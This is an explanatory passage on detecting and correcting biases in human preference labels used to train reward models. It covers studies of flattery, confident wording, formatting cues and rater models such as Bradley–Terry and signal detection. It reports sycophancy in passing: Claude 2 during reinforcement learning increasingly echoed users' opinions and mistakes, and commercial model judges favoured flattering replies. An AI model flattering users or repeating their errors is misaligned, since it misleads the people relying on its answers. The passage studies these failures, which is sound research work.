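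The same reward model preferred the agreeing reply to a bare correction 95% of the time, but this figure is harder to interpret. The bare correction gave no details, so the replies differed in how much they explained as well as in whether they agreed. Another reward model had also rated each agreeing reply the best of 4,096 attempts, so these replies were much more persuasive than ordinary flattery.

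The workers' errors don't show that they liked agreement. They were not the people who held the misconceptions, and Sharma and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of whether independent raters can tell convincing arguments for the truth from convincing arguments for falsehoods. Errors rose with difficulty, which suggests that many workers didn't know the answer. To separate the two explanations, a developer could add items in which the user's belief is true, so the agreeing reply is right. Raters who favour agreement would do much better on these items, while raters who just don't know the answer would do about as badly as before.

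An answer key can contain mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues warn that some of the claims they treated as misconceptions may turn out to be true. A more serious limitation is that every calibration item needs an answer somebody can establish, but raters may do worst on questions nobody can settle. Grouping items by difficulty helps a little because it shows whether errors increase as questions get harder, but it cannot show how raters do on the questions that nobody can settle.

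### Crowd workers and experts

A developer without an answer key can have experts judge a sample of the outputs that raters judged, and treat the experts' labels as the best available estimate of the truth. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) used this method to study confident wording. The researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. Crowd workers marked the outputs for several types of error. The researchers then labelled 300 examples for each type themselves, as a stand-in for experts.

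The workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and fewer cases where an output misrepresented information in the request. They missed more of these errors when the output was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. The workers thought cautious outputs contained more factual errors than outputs written without instructions about tone, but the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the researchers found fewer because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims.

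Another experiment measured how much each type of error affects an overall rating. One group of workers marked 900 outputs for ten types of error, and another rated the outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. A developer who collects only an overall preference may therefore have little warning that a model is getting facts wrong.

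Factual errors may have a low weight because raters notice them and forgive them, or because raters don't notice them. The comparison with the researchers' labels shows that workers miss many errors. Because workers also supplied the error marks for the regression, missed errors would make the estimated weight too low. A developer might be able to help raters who forgive errors by giving clearer instructions, but raters who miss errors need time, knowledge or help with checking.

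A developer can test whether haste causes errors by having raters judge some items under a time limit and others without one. If the errors disappear with more time, haste was the cause, but if they remain, the raters may lack the knowledge to check the claims and be relying on how confident the response sounds. Hosking and colleagues did not vary the time allowed, so their results don't show how much of the workers' error came from haste. Experts also have biases, and the experts in this study had proposed its hypothesis.

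### Agreement between raters

Developers often check the quality of labels by measuring how well raters agree, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. The workers who marked the 900 outputs did well by this measure, scoring from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But workers doing the same task in the experiment on confident wording missed many factual errors.

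Raters can agree with each other often and still be wrong most of the time. If each rater independently chooses the better of two responses with probability $p$, two raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. Raters therefore agree on 82% of pairs whether they are right 90% of the time or only 10% of the time. High agreement shows that something in the responses affects most raters in the same way, but that could be quality or a misleading cue. Removing raters who often disagree with the majority can make the labels worse, because the dissenters are right on pairs where a cue misleads most people.

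Raters who pass attention checks can still misjudge specific qualities of a response. Hosking and colleagues planted responses that a model had written for a different prompt, and workers rated them below the genuine response more than 97% of the time, so nearly all were paying attention. But the workers also marked the misplaced responses as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the prompt. They seem to have formed a general impression and let it influence their answers to specific questions. A developer who asks for a separate accuracy rating may therefore get a score that mostly reflects the rater's general impression.

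### Pairs that differ in one cue

Instructions about tone also change other features of a response. The instruction to sound cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so Hosking and colleagues had to leave refusals out of their main comparison. Raters also perceived simply worded outputs as less assertive. To isolate a cue, a developer needs two responses that differ only in that cue. If they are equally good and raters choose the version with the cue more than half the time, the cue is responsible. An 80% share would mean that the cue adds 1.4 on the log-odds scale, the value given to flattery in the pay-rise example.

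Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite a response to add the cue, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because they compared these two rewrites with each other, side effects of rewriting are less likely to be mistaken for effects of the cue. They used 100 prompts for each cue, and three people judged each pair, with the majority deciding. They gave the same pairs to four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and to three commercial language models acting as judges.

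On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, which both people and reward models strongly preferred. Across the five cues, the average correlation between having more of a cue and being chosen was −0.12 for people, a mild dislike, and +0.36 for a reward model.

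The human majority chose the flattering version only about half the time, so these raters favoured flattery far less than the invented rater who gives it 1.4. Reward models chose it slightly less often than people, but the commercial judges chose it 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with a language model may therefore introduce a bias towards flattery that the people did not have.

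Similar totals can also hide disagreement about individual pairs. Reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the flattery pairs. Tossing a coin would give about 50% disagreement.

Some of the reward models' bias may have come from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from that data. When only one response used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In ordinary responses, jargon may accompany real expertise, and a reward model can learn to score jargon itself highly. This would be an error in how the model generalises, even if every rater judged well.

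All these comparisons use the human majority as the standard, so they cannot show that raters are wrong. To show that, a developer must know that the two versions are equally good, which is hard to ensure. In one of the study's examples, the wordy version of a sentence about exercise adds a recommended duration and an effect on a stress hormone, so a rater who prefers it may simply want the extra information. The flattering version of another sentence drops a reference to research. Experts could check for such differences before raters see the pairs. With 100 pairs per cue, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. All the prompts were single questions in English, and flattery may work differently over a long conversation.

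### Regression on named features

A developer who already has thousands of labels can look for bias without collecting new ones. The method is to list features that might influence raters, record which response in each pair has more of each feature, and fit a model that predicts the choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are about equal. The fitted weight $\alpha_i$ is the change in log-odds associated with feature $i$ when the other listed features are equal.

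Sharma and colleagues applied this method to 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, using GPT-4 to judge each pair on 23 features. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful replies, other things being equal.

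No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, or roughly 0.24 in log-odds, which is much less than the 1.4 in the invented example. However, the fitting method shrinks weights towards zero, and an average over all prompts can hide a much larger effect on the few where the user is mistaken.

It is also unclear how much of agreement's effect on raters' judgements is error. GPT-4 judged which response better matched the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" that the user had stated or implied. Some of these matches deserve a higher rating, such as a vegetarian recipe for a user who says they are vegetarian. Similarly, a warm tone may be part of a good answer to someone who is upset but irrelevant to a question about tax.

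Raters' choices can correlate with length even if the raters have no bias towards it. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that raters care only about completeness and choose the more complete of two answers 73% of the time (log-odds of 1.0). If the longer answer is the more complete one in 70% of pairs, raters will choose the longer answer 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27% = 59% of the time.

Adding completeness to the regression removes this false effect only if the completeness labels are accurate. If 20% of them are wrong, the regression still gives length a weight of 0.27, which corresponds to choosing the longer answer 57% of the time when both answers have the same labelled completeness. This effect is slightly larger than the biggest effects in Sharma and colleagues' analysis. GPT-4's labels for truthfulness and relevance surely contain some mistakes, which could account for part of what looks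 like a preference for agreement.

The main pattern held when the analysis was repeated on six subsets of the data and with individual features left out. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on a few comparisons or on any one feature in the list. They cannot rule out an aspect of quality that was missing from the list or that GPT-4 consistently misjudged.

Even with a positive weight, the effect of training depends partly on which responses the policy already produces, as Shapira and colleagues' theory implies. During reinforcement learning for Claude 2, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's opinion and repeated the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N with the same reward model on a different policy, that policy repeated users' mistakes less often and was less influenced by answers they suggested.

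### Features that a reward model absorbs

Running the same kind of regression on a reward model's scores shows which features it rewards. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) compared a public reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses for 19 features. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, were intended targets. Revel and colleagues call the other 17 "spoiler features" because a model might learn them by accident. A feature's *imprint* is the difference in score between responses to the same prompt with and without that feature, when the other labelled features are equal.

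Training raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, on a scale where the trained model's scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. Much of the model's preference for eloquent text therefore came from earlier data, and a developer would be wrong to blame the HH-RLHF raters for it.

After training, the model still scored the rejected response above the chosen one in 26% of pairs, which Revel and colleagues call *alignment resistance*. The term may make the result sound worse than it is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the responses in every pair differed in score by 1.0, raters would choose the lower-scoring one 27% of the time, so even a reward model that had learned their scores perfectly would show about this much resistance. More notably, the model agreed with raters on 8% of pairs before training but disagreed on them afterwards.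 Rewriting responses in a more positive tone also tended to increase the model's disagreement with raters.

The mismatches are most useful as a list of labels to check. When the reward model agreed with raters both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo's judgement of helpfulness and harmlessness also agreed with them in 86% of cases. When the reward model disagreed with raters both times, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters in only 34%. Many of the labels in this second group may be mistakes, but the two models may also share a bias, as the commercial judges' shared preference for flattery suggests. Experts would have to examine the pairs to find out.

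### Features nobody named in advance

A regression on named features can find only the biases that somebody thought to list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, which they first released in October 2025, look for features in the responses themselves. They start with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild this difference from a few parts:

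$$e_A - e_B \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j d_j.$$

The 32 directions $d_j$ are the same for the whole dataset, while the amounts $z_j$ vary from pair to pair. The network is limited to an average of about four directions per pair, which pushes it towards directions that stand for recognisable differences. A positive $z_j$ means that A has more of the feature, and a negative $z_j$ means that B has more.

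To describe each feature, Movva and colleagues give a language model five pairs in which the feature is strong and ask it what distinguishes the responses. To test the description, they have another language model apply it to 300 other pairs, and they keep the feature only if these judgements correlate with $z_j$. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass. They then use regression to estimate how each remaining feature relates to raters' choices, allowing for differences in length.

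The researchers studied seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The datasets included HH-RLHF, votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. They also included PRISM and Community Alignment, in which people talked with language models about their values. The table shows some of the features and the change in a response's chance of winning associated with each.

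| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
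| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Raters in most of the datasets preferred direct answers and structured formatting, but many other preferences differed between datasets. Raters in HH-RLHF disliked uncertainty, which fits Hosking and colleagues' finding about assertive wording and the weight that Sharma and colleagues found on an authoritative tone. But in PRISM, where people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, raters disliked definitive opinions. Raters also favoured responses with a critical stance on Reddit but disfavoured them in Community Alignment. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a bias measured in one set of labels will appear in another.

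A few features explain much of what raters chose. The features averaged 0.672 on a measure of predictive accuracy where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, while a reward model trained to predict raters' choices averaged 0.766. Movva and colleagues calculate that the features achieve on average 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing, ranging from 30% on HH-RLHF to 93% on LMArena.

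Differences in data and method may explain why the figure for HH-RLHF is low when Sharma and colleagues found that 23 features did almost as well as a large reward model on data from the same collection. Sharma and colleagues used only the helpfulness comparisons and kept questions with right answers. They also had GPT-4 rate qualities such as truthfulness and relevance from the whole conversation, whereas the newer method used only the responses. Movva and colleagues tested a predictor based on the full embeddings, and its score on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674 when they added information about how each response related to its prompt.

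They warn that embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct, which is one reason they left out factual questions. Their method can find that raters like lists or dislike refusals, but it will rarely reveal that raters overlooked a false claim. It also cannot find a preference about a feature that never varies between responses. If both responses in every pair flatter the user, the labels don't show whether raters like flattery.

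The features are correlations, so a developer should read examples before calling them errors. Hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the 34-point drop for sustainability, because about 75% of the raters in Community Alignment described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In the examples, users who asked for help with formal outfits or building a website received advice on thrift shops or renewable-energy hosting, and the raters reasonably preferred replies that answered the question. A reward model trained on these sound choices could still learn to penalise sustainability even when it is relevant.

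On LMArena, by contrast, the strongest feature included pairs in which one response properly refused a toxic request and the other complied. Users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response, which any developer whose standard includes safety would count as an error. Formatting is more a matter of taste. Most Community Alignment raters preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

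### Raters whose judgement changes during the work

All the methods so far treat a rater's biases as fixed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed in September 2026, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that raters may also judge differently under sustained stress or after exposure to distressing material. In their model, the chance of choosing A over B depends on the rater's state $s$:

$$P_s(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A\mid s) - r(x,B\mid s)\big).$$

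If stress consistently shifts raters' judgements in one direction, averaging their labels would not remove the shift, as with any bias that affects only some labels. Raters who share working conditions may shift together, so checking whether they agree would not necessarily reveal it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that workers who label harmful content may carry the strain into later comparison tasks, or that the comparisons themselves may contain distressing material. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with much less about people who compare chatbot replies.

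One group of researchers has proposed an audit, with five predictions, thresholds for effect size, and a plan for a pilot study on public models. The audit would measure features of the models' replies, such as how quickly a reply validates the user's feelings and how much of the reply does this. The researchers suspect that an intense form of this style is a sign of strained raters, but they have not shown that their measures capture it reliably. Even if the style turned out to be common, it could have other causes, including rested raters who like warmth.

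A more direct test would use records of each rater's workload, breaks and earlier material, which probably only developers and their contractors have. Public datasets often include the time of each label but rarely these details. A company with those records could spread calibration items through the working day and check whether the same people make different errors after a long session or a run of disturbing content. It would also need to assign tasks at random, because otherwise the raters given the most disturbing material might already differ from the rest.

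## Writing the rater's bias into the statistical model

A developer who has found a cue that raters favour needs a *rater model* to correct the labels. This is an explicit description of how a rater's judgement depends on such things as true quality, cues and attention, and the developer can use it to infer quality from the rater's choices. Psychologists and statisticians built most of the available models for other purposes, such as marking exams, and the models differ in which errors they can represent. When a model can't represent an error, that error usually distorts the estimate of quality.

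| Rater model | Data it needs | Error it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| One noise level for all choices | Comparisons | A lean towards any kind of response |
| A table of error rates for each rater | Several raters on the same items | A mistake most raters make on the same items |
| A severity for each rater | Graded ratings, with overlap between raters | A lean that all raters share |
| Sensitivity and criterion | Items with known answers | Separate effects of several cues |
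| Bradley–Terry with a cue term | Items with known answers, with and without the cue | Cues missing from the list, and uneven attention |
| Attention times quality difference | Comparisons, plus evidence about attention | None, because it can fit any set of choices |

### One noise level for all choices

The simplest rater model is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which people choose better options more often but make random slips. The probability of choosing a response is proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its quality and $\lambda$ measures how consistent the rater is. For two responses, this gives

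$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\lambda(r_A - r_B)\big),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model when $\lambda = 1$. Halving $\lambda$ lowers a preference of 73% to 62%, but no positive value makes a rater choose the worse response more than half the time. On the pay-rise question, where the correct reply gets 40% of the votes, the formula can fit the data only if the wrong reply has the higher quality.

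*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long work will take, so the student probably wanted to finish sooner. But if we assume that mistakes are random, the student could just as easily have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

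### Error rates for each rater

Some raters are more accurate than others, and a developer can estimate how accurate each one is without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for errors in patients' medical records. In their model, each rater $m$ has a table of probabilities

$$h^{(m)}_{kc} = P(\text{rater } m \text{ answers } k \mid \text{the true answer is } c).$$

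Describing a rater's errors takes two numbers for a choice between two answers and 42 for a seven-point scale. The fitting method, expectation-maximisation (EM), can start from the majority's answer to each item and estimate how often each rater departs from it. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

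The method works only if raters make their mistakes independently. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the precise assumption that each rater behaves consistently and that, given an item's true answer, one rater's error doesn't make another's more likely. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) adds that the model has no term for item difficulty.

Flattery breaks the assumption because it misleads raters on the same items. Suppose many raters judge each pair in the running example, the order of the replies is random, and the better reply flatters in half the pairs. The majority picks the flattering reply every time, by 92% to 8% when it is better and by 60% to 40% when it is worse. The model then fits the data best by treating the flattering reply as always right. The fitted tables put the raters' accuracy at 76%, the average of 92% and 60%, when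 it is actually 66%.

### Severity in graded ratings

Exam boards have long had to deal with harsh and lenient markers, and the *many-facet Rasch model* is one of their standard tools. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to ratings of AI outputs. The log-odds that output $n$ gets rating $k$ rather than $k-1$ from rater $j$ on criterion $i$ are

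$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the output's quality, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity. The thresholds $\tau_{jk}$ describe how the rater uses the scale, for example whether they avoid its ends. If the log-odds are 1.0 for a rater of average severity, that rater gives the higher of two adjacent ratings 73% of the time. A rater who is harsher by 1.0 gives it 50% of the time.

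Raters in this model need not agree. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that raters of very different severity ought to give the same comment different ratings, and that each rater needs only to be consistent. But the sets of outputs they score must overlap. If one group of raters scores only outputs that nobody else scores, we cannot tell whether the group is harsh or its outputs are poor. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output and overlap between raters across outputs.

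They re-analysed 6,312 ratings that OpenAI collected for an early RLHF project on summarising text. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models trained in various ways, human writers, and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. A supervised model called T5 had the highest average rating of the language models, and the leading model trained on human feedback came third. After the correction for raters' severity and use of the scale, two models trained on human feedback came first and second, ahead of the human-written summaries.

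Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change in ranking to some sources having harsh raters and others lenient ones. However, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's scores by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately, after failing to estimate a version with a term for the source. Separate fits need not share a zero point, so the method may have produced some of the change. They had no independent measure of quality to show which ranking was right, and they call the work a proof of concept.

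Severity matters little in comparisons, since it cancels out. But flattery raises some outputs' ratings with every rater, so the model attributes the increase to the quality of those outputs. A developer could give each rater a separate severity for flattering outputs, but without known answers this would show only which raters are more susceptible to flattery than others.

### Signal detection

*Signal detection theory* separates a person's ability to tell two situations apart from a tendency to favour one answer. It describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. A *hit* is a report when the signal is present, and a *false alarm* is a report when it is absent. If $H$ and $F$ are the rates of hits and false alarms, and $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, then, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out,

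$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

The *sensitivity* $d'$ is the distance between the average evidence in the two situations, measured in units of the evidence's spread. The *criterion* $c$ is the position of the threshold, and it is zero when the observer favours neither answer.

For flattery, the signal is that the flattering reply is better. Raters in the running example choose the flattering reply 92% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse, so $d'$ is 1.15 and $c$ is −0.83. On plain pairs, where they are right 73% of the time either way, $d'$ is 1.23 and $c$ is zero. Flattery therefore shifts the threshold a long way but hardly changes the raters' ability to recognise a correct answer. A rater who didn't know the subject would have a low $d'$, and more training or time might help. These raters can already tell the replies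 apart, so the developer needs to remove the flattery or correct for it.

Separating a rater's threshold from its sensitivity is useful only if a bias moves the threshold and leaves sensitivity alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models, which many developers use as raters, and found it approximately true. Changing the order of the answer options moved the threshold by 0.78 on average and sensitivity by 0.16. In the 14 comparisons where neither condition pushed the model to an extreme, the threshold shifted reliably in all 14 and sensitivity in three.

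Other influences are harder to classify. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials on three language models to test whether temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, acts as a shift in criterion. Temperature also changed sensitivity. The formulas above assume that the evidence for the two situations has equal spread, but the spread was unequal in all three models. For AI raters, a developer should therefore treat $d'$ and $c$ as approximations and measure them again whenever the prompt changes.

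### Adding a cue to the Bradley–Terry model

Reward models already use the Bradley–Terry formula, so the most convenient way to describe a cue is to add a term to it:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + w(f_A - f_B)\big).$$

Here $q$ is true quality, $f$ is 1 if the response contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ is the size of the cue's effect. Each additional cue adds a term of the same form. The formula resembles the regression on named features in the previous section, except that true quality now has its own term, which the developer can estimate from calibration items.

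The fit takes only two measurements. When the better reply flatters, the log-odds of choosing it are $q + w$, where $q$ now stands for the quality difference. When the worse reply flatters, the log-odds of choosing the better one are $q - w$. In the running example, raters choose the better reply 92% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second:

$$q + w = \log\frac{0.92}{0.08} = 2.44, \qquad q - w = \log\frac{0.40}{0.60} = -0.41.$$

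Half the sum gives a quality effect of 1.02, and half the difference gives a cue effect of 1.42. Apart from rounding, these match the values of 1.0 and 1.4 used to construct the example. The calculation is the same as for signal detection, with log-odds in place of $z$.

The fit did not use pairs in which neither reply flatters, so these pairs provide a check. A quality effect of 1.02 predicts that raters will choose the better reply in such pairs 73% of the time, and they do. With 400 judgements of each kind, both effects have a margin of error of about 0.2, and chance alone could make the predicted and observed percentages differ by up to six points.

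A larger difference would mean that one cue term isn't enough. Suppose raters were right on 85% of neutral pairs, which corresponds to a quality effect of 1.73. Flattery would then add 0.7 to a correct reply but 2.1 to a wrong one. Subtracting 1.4 from every flattering reply would take too much from the correct replies and too little from the wrong ones.

The check can also pass when the estimates are wrong. If half the calibration pairs differ in quality by 0.2 and half by 1.8, the average is still 1.0, but pooling all the answers gives a quality effect of 0.91 and a cue effect of 1.25. The check still passes because the predicted figure for neutral pairs, 71%, is close to the observed 70%. To avoid this, a developer can give each pair its own quality term and have several raters judge each pair both with and without flattery.

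Adding the terms together is an assumption, and it matters most when raters weigh several criteria. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study people who score an item on several criteria and then give an overall verdict. They prove that when raters combine criteria in a more complicated way than adding them, a fitted linear model can do as badly as random guessing, up to a constant factor. It can also rank two criteria in the wrong order of importance if some combinations of scores are rare in the data.

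Their alternative assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the verdict, and it stays close to a linear model unless the data support a different one. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, it reduced the avoidable part of the prediction error by as much as 69% compared with linear regression, though this gain was modest relative to the noise in the ratings. The assumption is reasonable for cleanliness but less so for a cue such as flattery, which may please raters in small amounts but annoy them in large ones.

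### When raters don't look closely

All the models so far treat a near-even split as a sign that two responses are about equally good, or that a cue has cancelled out the difference. A split can also be even because raters did not notice a large difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, puts this into the model by letting attention vary from pair to pair:

$$\text{log-odds of choosing A} = \eta + a\,\Delta.$$

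$\Delta$ is the difference in quality that a rater would see after considering everything relevant. The *attention* $a$, which is zero or more, determines how much this difference affects the choice. The *default* $\eta$ covers influences that don't depend on quality, such as the order of the responses or a preference for a familiar format.

The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory. A rater gains from choosing well but loses $\kappa$ for each unit of information used. Under the best strategy, the log-odds of choosing one option over the other, given the facts of the case, equal a general tendency plus the difference in payoff divided by $\kappa$. Attention is therefore $1/\kappa$, which is low where checking takes a lot of effort. Xing presents the equation for actual labels as motivated by this theory rather than strictly derived from it.

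Suppose two programs differ in quality by only 0.1, and raters examine them fully ($a = 1$). Another two differ by 2.0 because one has a serious security hole, but finding it takes an hour and raters spend two minutes ($a = 0.05$). Both pairs have log-odds of 0.1, so raters choose the better program 52% of the time in each. A Bradley–Terry model would therefore estimate a quality difference of 0.1 for both pairs, even though the difference in the second is large and raters lacked the time to find it.

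More labels are an expensive remedy for low attention. With no default, the number needed to identify the better response is at least

$$\frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{a^2\Delta^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of error. At 5%, the programs with the hidden hole need at least 324 labels. If raters gave them full attention, a majority of three would be enough. And if the default favours the worse program by more than $a\Delta$, no number of labels will identify the better one.

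### The test on cycles

Uneven attention can leave a trace in the data. If each response has a single score, the log-odds around any cycle of comparisons must add up to zero:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds around every cycle add up to zero. Attention that is the same for every pair only rescales the scores, so the sums stay at zero, but attention that varies between pairs usually makes some of them nonzero.

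When the test fails, a Bradley–Terry model can rank responses wrongly even if most raters choose correctly on every pair. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and raters find the difference between B and C much easier to see than the other differences. The table uses one of Xing's attention levels and an equal number of comparisons for each pair.

| Pair | Quality difference | Attention | Raters choose the better one | Bradley–Terry fit |
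|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which add up to 2.0 rather than zero. The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first. B's large margin over C raises its score, while A's margin over C looks small because raters barely notice how much better A is.

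Xing ran the test on public votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each language model as an item. Removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, weighted by votes, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. If every model had a single score, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

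The misfit is real but small. The best set of scores loses about 0.003 bits of information per comparison, and less than half of that remains after allowing for sampling noise. If ties count as half a win for each side, the evidence is weaker, with a 6% probability of a misfit this large arising by chance. The result also doesn't show that attention is the cause, because the votes combine many users and many kinds of question. One model may beat another at coding and lose to a third at poetry, which would create cycles even if people voted carefully.

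The test also cannot detect a bias like the one in the running example. A cue that adds 1.4 to every flattering response gives each response a consistent score, so every cycle still adds up to zero.

To examine attention more directly, Xing used data from an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known on every trial. The effect of a given difference on choices varied sixfold between people. For the same difference, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, though people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

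Response times gave information about the size of the difference between the bars, while a single choice gave almost none. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing therefore suggests that developers record response times. This is easy to try, but in this experiment people could see every difference. A rater who never suspects a security hole may answer quickly and confidently, so a short response time does not necessarily mean that the rater has noticed the important differences.

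Without such extra evidence, the attention model is too flexible to correct the rater's bias, because comparisons alone cannot separate the rater's default, the rater's attention and the difference in quality.

### Learning the bias from data

Each of these models requires the developer to decide in advance what form the bias takes. Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the form instead. They simulated people moving around a grid with rewarding and harmful squares, and tried to infer how much each square was worth from the routes people took. Some were short-sighted, some put off going for larger rewards, and others were over- or underconfident about where a step would take them. Half the versions of the simulated people also made random slips.

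Researchers cannot infer both what people want and how they are biased from data alone, so they tried adding one of two assumptions. In one approach, they knew the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, much as right answers are known for calibration items. The network learned how the person planned on those grids and then inferred the rewards on the rest. In the other approach, they knew none of the rewards, so they started the network as a model of an ideal planner and then adjusted it to fit the data.

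Each method was scored by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards. On average across all the simulated people, learning from known rewards scored 89.5% of the maximum, and starting from an ideal planner scored about 86%. Networks that assumed random slips scored 80%, and those that assumed perfect planning scored 67%. Without the ideal starting point, the score fell to about 3%, so most of that method's performance depended on the initial assumption.

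Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. When the simulated person was an ideal planner, exact calculation achieved 98%, while the network that learned from known rewards achieved 87%. Their full results support this conclusion only for simulated people who made no random slips. For those people, an exact calculation that wrongly assumed perfect planning still achieved 88–99%. With random slips added, it often failed badly, and its average across all the simulated people was 72%. Real raters make random slips, so the case for learning the bias is stronger than the conclusion suggests, although the researchers didn't test an exact calculation that allowed for slips.

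These were simple simulations, and inferring what somebody wants from a route is different from inferring quality from a comparison. The simulations also relied on the assumption that a person has the same bias in every task, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. A rater who likes flattery in casual conversation may not like it in a medical answer. Still, known rewards helped so much that developers have good reason to spend money on calibration items, whether they write the bias down or train a network to find it. Shah and colleagues recommend combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

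A known bias can even help an observer infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who must pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who knows about the optimism learns which reward the person prefers, but one who doesn't may conclude that the person isn't afraid of the hole.

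### How accurate the rater model must be

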